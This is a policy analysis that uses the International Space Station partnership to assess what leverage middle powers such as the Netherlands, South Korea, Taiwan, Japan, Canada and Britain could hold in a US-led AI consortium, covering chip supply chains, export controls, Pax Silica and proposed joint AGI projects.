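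The station's fixed shares do not follow the model closely. Canada supplied the hardest part to do without and received the smallest share, 2.3%. Spending explains the shares better. By late 2001 Canada had spent about an eighth of what the three junior partners had spent together, and its 2.3% was about a tenth of their combined 23.4%. Being needed may have helped Canada keep its place and improve its terms, but it did not earn Canada a larger share than its spending would predict.

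### What the model leaves out

The model treats the United States as a single actor that always wants the project, but in 2025 the White House and Congress disagreed over Orion. An indispensable part is worth little to a leader who wants to cancel the whole project. In the model, a half share of a project worth 100 is 50, and that share falls to zero if the project is worth nothing.

The model can include mutual dependence, as in the fourth case, but the size of that dependence is hard to estimate. If each side lost 40 in a breakdown, the formula would again give each 50, because the equal losses would cancel out. Each would still have a strong reason not to carry out a threat. This fits Russia's behaviour in 2022, when it complained about sanctions but kept the station in orbit.

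The partners also expected to deal with each other again. Article 24 of the treaty, as published by the Government of Canada, calls for a review meeting every three years from 1999. A partner that exploited one shortage could face a less generous leader at the next negotiation. Concern for its reputation also limited the United States, because NASA wanted partners for the Moon when it decided to launch Columbus and Kibo. That concern did not stop NASA from pausing Gateway, so its effect evidently depends on what else the leader wants.

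NASA's chair could decide when the partners disagreed, but Jacobs and See report that the boards could become paralysed when NASA needed the dissenting partner's support. A partner could therefore sometimes delay a decision without making a threat. This leverage works best when the leader needs the partner's help to do something new, and poorly when the leader wants to stop doing something.

### Hardware that only one customer can use

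A contribution can also give the leader leverage over the partner. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) defines specific assets as those worth significantly more inside a particular relationship than outside it. Its example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers immediately or without cost.

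Columbus was a specific asset in this sense, because a laboratory built to attach to one station is of little use without it. Economists call the resulting danger hold-up. Once one side has made such an investment, the other can demand better terms, because the investor has nowhere else to use it.

Suppose the partner in the model spends 15 on a part that only this project can use, and the leader could replace it for 20. If they bargain after the partner has spent the money, the partner receives 10 and loses 5. A partner that expects this will not build the part, even though it can do so more cheaply than the leader. If they agree on terms beforehand, they can divide the saving of 5. If they split it evenly, the leader pays 17.5 and each side gains 2.5.

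This is a strong argument for fixing shares and launch duties before the partners spend much money, as the station agreements tried to do. But Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything. The gaps matter most when something large and unexpected happens and each side depends on the other. The station agreements fixed Europe's percentage of crew time, but the United States could still shrink the total to which that percentage applied.

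Williamson also describes how a buyer with many possible suppliers at the start can have very few once work is under way. This happened to the United States when it chose to retire the Shuttle before a replacement was ready, which left Russia as the only seller of crew transport. Jacobs and See list a similar question that the station agreements had not settled: what happens if a partner supplies too little of something after others have designed their own systems around it?

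Companies can deal with such dependence by signing long contracts or merging. States can also sign long contracts, but they are unlikely to merge their space agencies. Williamson points out that a court of last resort also limits what each side can threaten, but the station treaty provides no such court. He cites more than 800 empirical tests of this theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results, but they mainly concern firms and are only indirect evidence about governments.

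Ownership affects these bargains because it determines who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) explain that control of an asset strengthens its owner's position in later bargaining and so encourages the owner to invest in it. In the standard model, it is best to give control to whoever makes the most important specialised investments or has indispensable skills. This helps explain Jacobs and See's finding that partners felt less responsible for hardware that NASA would own.

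Giving everyone a veto also has a drawback. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) summarises a paper by Hart and John Moore about a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef who might organise a voyage. The paper's main lesson is that people who are not essential to a project should not be able to block it. Canada's exit clause goes further by removing much of the blocking power of a partner described in the treaty as essential.

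A partner can reduce the risk by building something with other uses. Williamson notes that redesigning a product can make it less specific to one buyer, though it may then perform less well for that buyer. ESA is trying something similar by proposing to turn the Orion module into a cargo tug. If NASA abandoned Orion, the plan would give Europe another use for its work, but Europe would still lose leverage.

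### Chokepoints in a network

A part that one project needs is different from a hub that a whole network uses. Farrell and Newman (2019) study networks such as the one banks use to send payment messages. A state with authority over a hub can limit or penalise others' use of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The state can also get information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, treats both as ways to turn a position in a network into a bargaining advantage.

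Farrell and Newman distinguish the leverage of controlling a network hub from ordinary dependence on a supplier that has no substitute. Most of the station cases involve ordinary dependence. Canada supplied one arm to one project, and NASA could in principle have ordered another. A network hub is harder to replace because few users will switch, even to a better alternative, until many others agree to switch too.

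The Soyuz came closest to being a chokepoint, since every partner's astronauts needed it between 2011 and 2020. Once NASA had paid for a working alternative, its partners' astronauts could use it too, and NASA did not have to persuade thousands of users to switch. A state that hosts a widely used part of the AI supply chain might keep its position for longer, but only if its customers could not pay for a shared alternative.

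The United States was the hub of the station partnership, since NASA managed the whole station and had a memorandum with every other agency. Article 14 of the treaty also requires American agreement before any partner adds a new capability to the station.

Farrell and Newman add that a state with a central position also needs laws and institutions that let it use the hub. They argue that the United States could obtain information from internet companies without its allies' consent, but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet. It could cut others off from financial messaging only with its allies' agreement. The need for joint action gave the allies some influence, which the junior partners on the station lacked when NASA stopped work on its own hardware.

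### Influence without being needed

Small allies can also influence the United States without supplying anything irreplaceable. Robert Keohane argued this in "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971). Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power?*, explains that America's open system of government let foreign leaders appeal to the country's missionary zeal or cultivate officials with narrow interests of their own. Long calls this derivative power, because the smaller state gets a larger one to act on its behalf.

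James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's account and sorts the tactics into bargaining, lobbying, and bonding through political and institutional ties. The junior partners tried all three. Europe's freeze on its station funding was bargaining, the case that Europe and Canada put to Congress was lobbying, and Japan's 2015 agreement was bonding. None of these changed American policy quickly, and Japan's technical case for launching Kibo earlier worked better.

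Long identifies two other sources of small-state power: a special resource of the state's own, such as oil or a strategic location, and collective power, gained by acting with other small states. The junior partners made little use of collective power. Even when Europe and Canada protested within days of each other in 2001, they mainly dealt with NASA separately, and Italy later bargained separately from ESA for Moon landings.

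Long also borrows the political scientist Robert Dahl's distinction between how likely a state is to change another's behaviour and the range of behaviour it can change. Russia had a great deal of power over the price of a seat but much less over American foreign policy, as the sanctions of 2022 showed. Panama was unusual in that its position on the canal had wider effects. Long reports that Panama used its territory to bring about major changes in American policy, although this took nearly a decade.

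### Prestige and alliance ties as another explanation

The partners may have received what they did mainly because Washington valued them as allies and wanted the prestige of leading an international project. The need for their contributions does not explain three decisions well. Reagan invited them before they had supplied any hardware, and NASA launched Columbus and Kibo although the station could run without either. Canada's astronaut flew around the Moon before Canada had delivered the arm it had promised in return.

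Alliance ties explain much less well why the results changed over time. Canada, Europe and Japan were American allies when NASA postponed the larger crew in 2001, protected their laboratories in 2005 and stopped Gateway in 2026. The results differed because of what the United States wanted, what it had already built and what it would lose by stopping. Russia was not an American ally, yet it received more cash from NASA than the junior partners did.

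Political relations are another possible explanation for Russia's success. Resnick argues in *Allies of Convenience* that American leaders negotiate less effectively with unfriendly autocratic states than with friendly liberal ones. Russia's government became more hostile during the same years that NASA paid it more, so the rise in prices is consistent with both this explanation and NASA's dependence on Russia. But when relations were at their worst in 2022, NASA had Crew Dragon, and the two agencies exchanged seats without payment. This strongly suggests that the lack of a substitute had raised the price.

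Alliance and prestige therefore seem to explain much of the junior partners' standing, especially their original invitation and the decision to launch their laboratories. The need for a partner's contribution better explains the money Russia received and probably some of Canada's gains in 1994.

### How much these cases can prove

Nine disputes are too few to measure the separate effects of necessity, delivery, ownership and exit terms. They are also not independent, since all involve the United States and most involve the same agency and treaty. Later negotiators also knew what had happened in earlier disputes. NASA's experience with Russia may have made it more willing to pay for substitutes, which would reduce the leverage of every later partner.

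Several entries in the table depend on judgement. NASA might have been able to replace Canada's arm faster than seemed possible in 1994, and only the substitute for Soyuz has a reliable price. Governments may also have made private concessions that changed the result. Japan, for example, could have received more in 2015 than the two governments announced.

Columbus and Kibo show that a partner did not have to be indispensable to receive a valuable benefit. Europe supplied an essential part of Orion, but this did not give it control over whether the programme continued.

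## What middle powers could bring to an AI consortium led by the United States

Building one of the most capable AI systems takes chips, memory, electricity, data centres, researchers, data and testing. American companies lead in designing chips and training AI systems, but they buy most of their advanced chips and memory from Asia, whose factories depend on Dutch machines. American AI companies therefore already rely on suppliers in the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, whereas the station partners had to build something new before NASA could rely on it.

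### What goes into a frontier model

Most leading AI systems are built around large language models. A developer trains one by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Further training teaches it to write code, solve problems and follow instructions. Training takes thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months, and running the finished model for customers takes many more chips. People in the field call this processing power "compute" and measure it in operations, the individual calculations the chips perform.

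No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints them on silicon wafers with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to each processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Most of this memory comes from South Korea. The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which can draw about a gigawatt, as much power as a city uses.

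A middle power cannot match American companies' spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five of these companies will make more than US$700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. A middle power's best offer is therefore something its partners cannot quickly buy elsewhere.

### The candidate contributions

The shares below are approximate figures for 2025. The times and costs of substitutes are rough estimates based on comparable projects.

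| Contribution | Share or capacity | Substitute | Once or continuously | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV lithography | The whole market | Ten years or more, many billions of dollars | New machines for each expansion, constant servicing | ASML, under Dutch export licences |
| South Korean memory | Four-fifths of HBM | About three years and more than US$10 billion for each new plant | Continuously | Samsung and SK Hynix |
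| Taiwanese fabrication | 70% of contract chipmaking, 90% of the most advanced | Four to five years and tens of billions of dollars for a large site | Continuously | TSMC, in which the state owns about 6% |
| Japanese materials and tools | Half of silicon wafers, most light-sensitive coatings for EUV | One to several years for each product | Materials continuously, tools for each expansion | Many companies, one of them owned by a state fund |
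| Power and sites | One gigawatt is about 1.4% of Canada's electricity or 6% of Norway's | Two to five years for an American site | Continuously | Often state-owned utilities, but American companies own the chips |
| British safety testing | About £66 million a year | One or two years, tens of millions of pounds a year | For each new model | The state runs the tests, companies grant access |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the British think tank Chatham House describes this monopoly as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. An American competitor could learn from ASML's success, but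 it would still need suppliers for some of the most precise mirrors and light sources ever made.

If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories would keep using the machines they had, but they could not expand and would gradually run short of spare parts and expert help. Refusing to service existing machines would therefore hurt chip production sooner than refusing to sell new ones.

An interruption in South Korean memory supplies would have an effect much sooner, because every new AI chip needs its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A long interruption would delay deliveries of finished chips within months. The best substitute supplier is Micron, an American company that makes most of the HBM that South Korea does not. Micron is building more plants in the United States, but any company would need at least a few years to add much capacity. South Korea's leverage is therefore strongest during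 a shortage and should weaken as new plants open.

Taiwan would be the hardest supplier to replace at short notice. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, using a process a generation behind its most advanced one in Taiwan. It has since promised to invest US$165 billion in Arizona. Each new American plant makes Taiwan easier to replace, even though TSMC owns the plants in both places.

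Taiwan probably has more leverage over American AI than any other candidate, but it too would struggle to turn that into a place in a consortium. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with it, so Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty like the station's, and it is probably the candidate least likely to get a seat under its own name. It also relies on American support against China, so threatening to withhold chips would be very risky.

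Japan has many smaller specialities. Its companies make about half the world's silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive coating (photoresist) used in EUV lithography. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply this coating. Japan's government has unusually direct control over one photoresist maker, JSR, because a state-backed fund bought it in 2024.

Japan has already tried using such materials for political leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running by drawing on stocks, other suppliers and Japanese companies' plants abroad, and their government paid to develop domestic production. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that withholding materials can cause considerable alarm without forcing a concession,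 and that it gives customers a reason to find permanent alternatives.

Electricity is a less specialised contribution. Chatham House argues that energy may be middle powers' greatest potential source of leverage, because it could be the main constraint on AI by 2030. Canada and the Nordic countries can offer a cool climate and relatively clean electricity, and the Gulf states can offer cheap fossil fuels. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Norway generates roughly 155 terawatt-hours a year, so to host a few such sites it would have to build more power stations or cut other uses of electricity. Canada generates about four times as much as Norway.

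Chatham House is probably right about the value of energy, but no single host would have much leverage before construction. If Canada asked for too much, a company could build in Sweden, the United Arab Emirates or Texas. The host would have more leverage once the data centre was running, because its owner could not move it quickly. But the chips become outdated within a few years, and the United States can refuse to license replacements.

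Governments have more direct control over electricity than over most other things they could contribute. State-owned companies such as Hydro-Québec, Norway's Statkraft and Sweden's Vattenfall generate much of it, so a government could promise electricity much as ESA promised a cargo ship.

Britain's main specialised contribution would be testing AI models. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, examines advanced models for risks such as helping users mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The institute's skilled staff would take time to replace, but the United States has its own government testing centre and several private groups that do similar work.

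Testers also need the companies' permission. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access like that of its own risk teams. This would make their work more useful, but the company would still decide whether to grant the access.

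Researchers and data are harder for a government to contribute. Britain educated many of the people behind DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, but Google bought the company in 2014 for around US$500 million. DeepMind's London staff now help build an American company's models, so Britain can't count their work as a national contribution. Industrial data is more promising. Brookings argues that Japanese companies could let a shared model learn from factory records without the raw data leaving the plant. Japan could later withhold new records, but it could not easily remove what the model had already learned.

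### Dutch exports and the limits of a chokepoint

The Netherlands is the best test of whether control of an AI chokepoint lets a small state refuse an American demand. Since about 2018, the United States has pressed the Dutch government to limit ASML's sales to China. The Dutch had licensed ASML to send one EUV machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, but let the licence expire in 2019 after American officials objected. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

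The next dispute was over deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer wavelengths of light. The best of them can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several steps. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking tools to China and asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. They agreed in principle in January 2023, and from that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced DUV machines.

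In October 2023 the United States went further without waiting for Dutch agreement. It claimed authority over some older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories, because the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained control of licensing for those models by adopting much of the American policy. ASML still needed a licence, but it could apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

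Dutch ministers had their own reasons to restrict these exports, since they too worried about Chinese military use and about losing Europe's lead in the technology. The 2023 agreement is therefore weak evidence that they gave in to pressure. The evidence from 2019 is stronger, because they had approved the sale before the Americans objected.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, is a harder test. Stanciuc reports that it would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would also cover more deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines than current rules do and tighten limits on maintaining those already in China.

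China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to US$9 billion in sales is at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has argued that cutting off sales would only encourage Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster.

The Dutch government first tried to persuade the Americans privately. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that by late June its ministers had made two trips to Washington over the bill in a short period. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Congress moved in July to attach three export-control measures to its defence bill. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the Act would be harder to block there than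 as a separate bill.

In November the foreign ministry publicly called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government was working with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask the Americans not to enforce it and would consider European countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. The same day, Nieuws.nl reported that the Dutch parliament had asked Congress not to pass the bill in its present form (*Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026).

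Dutch members of parliament also argued that the restrictions could weaken the technological lead Washington wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the plan "extremely unwise".

The campaign had not stopped the measures by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip-export bills for the defence package on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills. On 4 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and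 ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. Congress had not yet held the final vote.

So far, the Netherlands has been able to slow and shape American demands more than refuse them. It kept a large part of ASML's Chinese business for years after the United States first objected, which is a substantial benefit. However, American chipmaking tool companies were also selling to China, so Dutch bargaining may not explain all of the American restraint.

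The Dutch have not publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from American customers or from TSMC, which makes chips for them. Doing so would deprive ASML of some of its largest buyers. ASML could also lose access to American parts, because it makes essential components of its EUV light source in San Diego. Brookings notes that American rules can also apply to equipment made abroad with American technology. Dutch leverage therefore depends on a company whose production the United States could disrupt.

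The dispute is also about sales to China rather than supplying the United States. ASML's monopoly would help the Dutch more if Washington wanted extra machines quickly. To stop a sale, Washington needs only enough control over ASML's parts, staff or customers to deter defiance.

Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their place in the supply chain as leverage, because that would invite confrontation. Chatham House is more willing to call it leverage. The Dutch government has acted more as Brookings advises, and has won delay and consultation but not yet a clear refusal.

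### How an AI project differs from a station

A trained model is a file of weights, so one country can give another a copy and keep using its own, although each needs enough chips to run it. By contrast, Europe's Columbus laboratory could be attached to only one station, and an hour of crew time that Japan used was no longer available to Europe.

If each member of an AI consortium received a copy of the model's weights, it could keep using the model after it left. No space station partner could take its share of the station home. The United States would have good reasons to refuse to share copies, since each one gives spies another target and a member could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It would probably keep the weights in data centres it controlled and give partners access over a network.

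It is much easier to cut off network access to an AI model overnight than to exclude a Canadian astronaut who is already aboard the space station. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

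A supplier's position also weakens after training ends, because the leader can copy the finished model. Suppose South Korea provides the memory for a training run and leaves the consortium the following day. The leader keeps the model, just as NASA would have kept Canada's arm if Canada had left the station. Unlike the arm, which would have needed spare joints, the model file needs no replacement parts. South Korea could still withhold memory for the next model and for new chips to run this one, so its leverage would depend on what the leader wanted next.

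Private ownership also makes commitments harder. ESA could promise a module because it was paying a company to build one. The Dutch government can forbid ASML to export a machine, but it does not own the machines and has no ordinary power to order ASML to give one away. An EUV machine costs about €200 million or more, so to contribute ten, the Netherlands would have to spend at least €2 billion or persuade ASML to accept some other reward.

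The United States has the same problem, because private companies own the leading models and most of the data centres. The June directive shows that the government can restrict what these companies offer, but its promise of access would still need their agreement or a law that bound them.

AI developers' needs also change faster than NASA's did. Canada accepted the invitation to join the station in 1985 and delivered its robotic arm in 2001, when the station still needed it. An AI consortium that ordered a factory in 2026 might not receive its first useful output until 2030 or later. By then developers might want a different kind of memory or a different balance between training and running models.

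Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, the same ability would take roughly 1,300 times less compute after four years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. Part of the difference arises because MIRI's estimate measures how quickly followers catch up, and catching up is easier once someone else has shown what works. At either rate, a contribution of compute sized for today's model could be far too large for the same task a few years later, though developers will probably want to do much harder tasks.

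Secrecy reduces the public credit that a partner can expect. Millions of people saw Canadarm2 on television, and Canada put it on a banknote, but a South Korean memory stack sits inside an American server in a building that few people may enter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that AI laboratories rarely share even a basic measure of how well their models learn during training. A government whose contribution improved a secret training method might be unable to tell its parliament what it had paid for.

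### Better algorithms and scarce memory

Hardware suppliers have less leverage if developers can make progress without much more hardware. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability from the same number of operations, had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

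backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this figure includes the later stages of training. The post worries that such modest requirements will undermine international agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips. The same reasoning applies to a consortium, because a supplier cannot easily stop a training run that needs only a small part of the leader's existing chips.

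Memory was scarce throughout the industry in 2026, as AI data centres competed for it with the makers of phones and computers. This suggests that hardware still mattered despite better algorithms.

The two facts are compatible because training the final model is only one use of compute. Companies also need it to serve customers and to test new ideas, so algorithmic progress depends on hardware too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

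Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, in which

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose research progresses at a pace proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. If a long interruption in memory supplies left a laboratory with half the experimental compute it had planned for, and its research labour stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of the planned pace. If AI systems did all the research and the shortage also halved their number, the pace would fall to 50%. A 10% loss of experimental compute, with labour unchanged, would leave the pace at about 95%.

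These percentages depend on the assumed exponents, and a sudden shortage could be worse because a laboratory would need time to reorganise its work. They still illustrate how hardware leverage in AI differs from Russia's control of crew transport. NASA could send nobody to the station without Soyuz, whereas an American laboratory that lost access to new South Korean memory could keep using the chips it had and progress more slowly.

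A slower pace could still matter a great deal to a government that believed it was in a race with China. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also drives better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute delays new abilities both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help only a little in small training runs but much more in large ones. A laboratory short of chips might therefore miss some algorithmic gains altogether.

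On balance, Kaplan's statement weakens the case that hardware suppliers could veto any particular model. The memory shortage supports a more limited claim, that a major supplier could affect how fast a laboratory improves its models and how many people it can serve. The supplier would have that leverage only while memory was scarce, and a new algorithm that needed less memory could reduce the leverage before any new factory opened.

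### Public credit and leverage

The contributions the public could most easily recognise are mostly not the ones the United States would find hardest to replace. The ratings below are judgements based on what substitutes exist, how visible each contribution is, and how dependent the partner itself is.

| Contribution | Public credit | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Moderate, because ASML is famous but its machines are out of sight | High over several years, reduced by ASML's need for American parts |
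| South Korean memory | Low | High during a shortage, then falling |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Low without a formal seat | Very high at short notice, reduced by Taiwan's need for American protection |
| Japanese materials and tools | Low | Moderate, and higher for products with a single supplier |
| Power and sites | High, especially for a large named data centre | Low before construction, moderate afterwards |
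| British safety testing | High if the results are public | Low while companies can release models without it |

A data centre is the closest AI equivalent to Columbus or Kibo. It stands on national soil, and the host can give it a national name and have a prime minister open it. The United Arab Emirates has used its money and energy supplies to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. Chatham House describes the country as a "valued partner" that won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. But owning the building would give a host little independence if the United States controlled the chips inside. Brookings warns that Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, would remain exposed to American export rules.

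Testing could also bring prestige at a modest cost. An institute that found a dangerous flaw in a new model could put its name on the report, and other governments might rely on its judgement. But a company could publish less of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR, or choose another tester. Britain would gain much more influence if the United States needed the institute's approval to release a jointly built model, but that power would come from an agreed rule, since other organisations could also do the testing.

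South Korea's memory chips are valuable, but few voters would recognise them as a national contribution. The country could combine a reliable supply of chips with a research centre or data centre that carried its name. Japan did something similar on the space station, where it had a visible laboratory, Kibo, and its cargo ships delivered batteries that NASA needed.

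## Terms that would protect a smaller partner in an AI consortium

No group of governments has yet agreed to build advanced AI together under American leadership. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Researchers have proposed a joint project in which the United States would hold a majority of the votes, and a separate project that middle powers would run without the United States.

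### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. The signatories include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Canada had not joined by the June summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists Canada's absence among the common criticisms of the group, along with its lack of focus and its centring on the United States. Bean still considers the group the best placed of its kind.

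Members of Pax Silica take on few duties and receive few firm promises. In the founding declaration, included in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no shares, budget, voting rules or dispute procedure. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in Chinese state media.

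On 15 November 2026 ten members, including the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, from chipmaking know-how to ports, and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It does not create a common list of controlled technologies or binding export rules, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). In March the State Department had said it intended to put US$250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved.

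Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate statement committing them to AI policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country could therefore give up some freedom to regulate AI without being guaranteed access in return.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, and by November it was publicly opposing the American bill that would restrict ASML's sales to China. It therefore has some reason to doubt the claim by Jacob Helberg, the American official who founded Pax Silica, that the arrangement is "a two-way street" (IANS, *AI security*, 2026).

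### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation, has a much more detailed plan, in which several democracies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, though its author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

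The model for these terms is Intelsat, the international organisation that developed the first global satellite communications network. *Forethought series*, a summary of the research, describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. That averages just under 2% each, slightly less than Canada's share of the space station.

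With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone and block any decision it disliked. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree.

The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree, which could let the United States pass major decisions alone. Companies could buy shares in the project but could not vote with them. If they bought the 23% of shares on offer to newcomers, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%.

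One or more private companies would build the models under contract, and the new organisation would own the models. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

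Under Forethought's proposal, members could contribute money, goods or services. They would receive votes, a share of the profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy advanced chips. They would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. That limit already looks too high to give the project a monopoly, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but the project could change the limit.

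### A project run by middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their resources and build their own leading models. Its 29 authors include researchers at Oxford, KAIST in South Korea, Mila in Quebec and RWTH Aachen in Germany.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the plan on an OECD site, recommends that countries share the cost of training a model, because that cost is the same however many people use it, and that each country run its own copies. It compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies.

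Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost US$6.6 billion in 2028, up from about US$0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading chip cluster will cost US$20.6 billion. Eight countries could buy such a cluster for about US$2.6 billion each. But a leading laboratory does many experiments and several large training runs, so one purchase would not keep the partnership competitive for long.

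The plan leaves its most important terms to the founding members. They would decide whether to license the models to each country, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they gave. The plan calls for appointed managers to have enough freedom to act quickly, but it does not include a voting rule.

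| Arrangement | Who decides | Who holds the models | What a contributor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Each government for itself, with the United States convening | The companies that build them | An effort to provide access, and a place in working groups |
| Forethought's joint project | The United States on most matters, with the other founders on major ones | The project, with encrypted parts in each founding country | Votes, profits and the right to buy chips |
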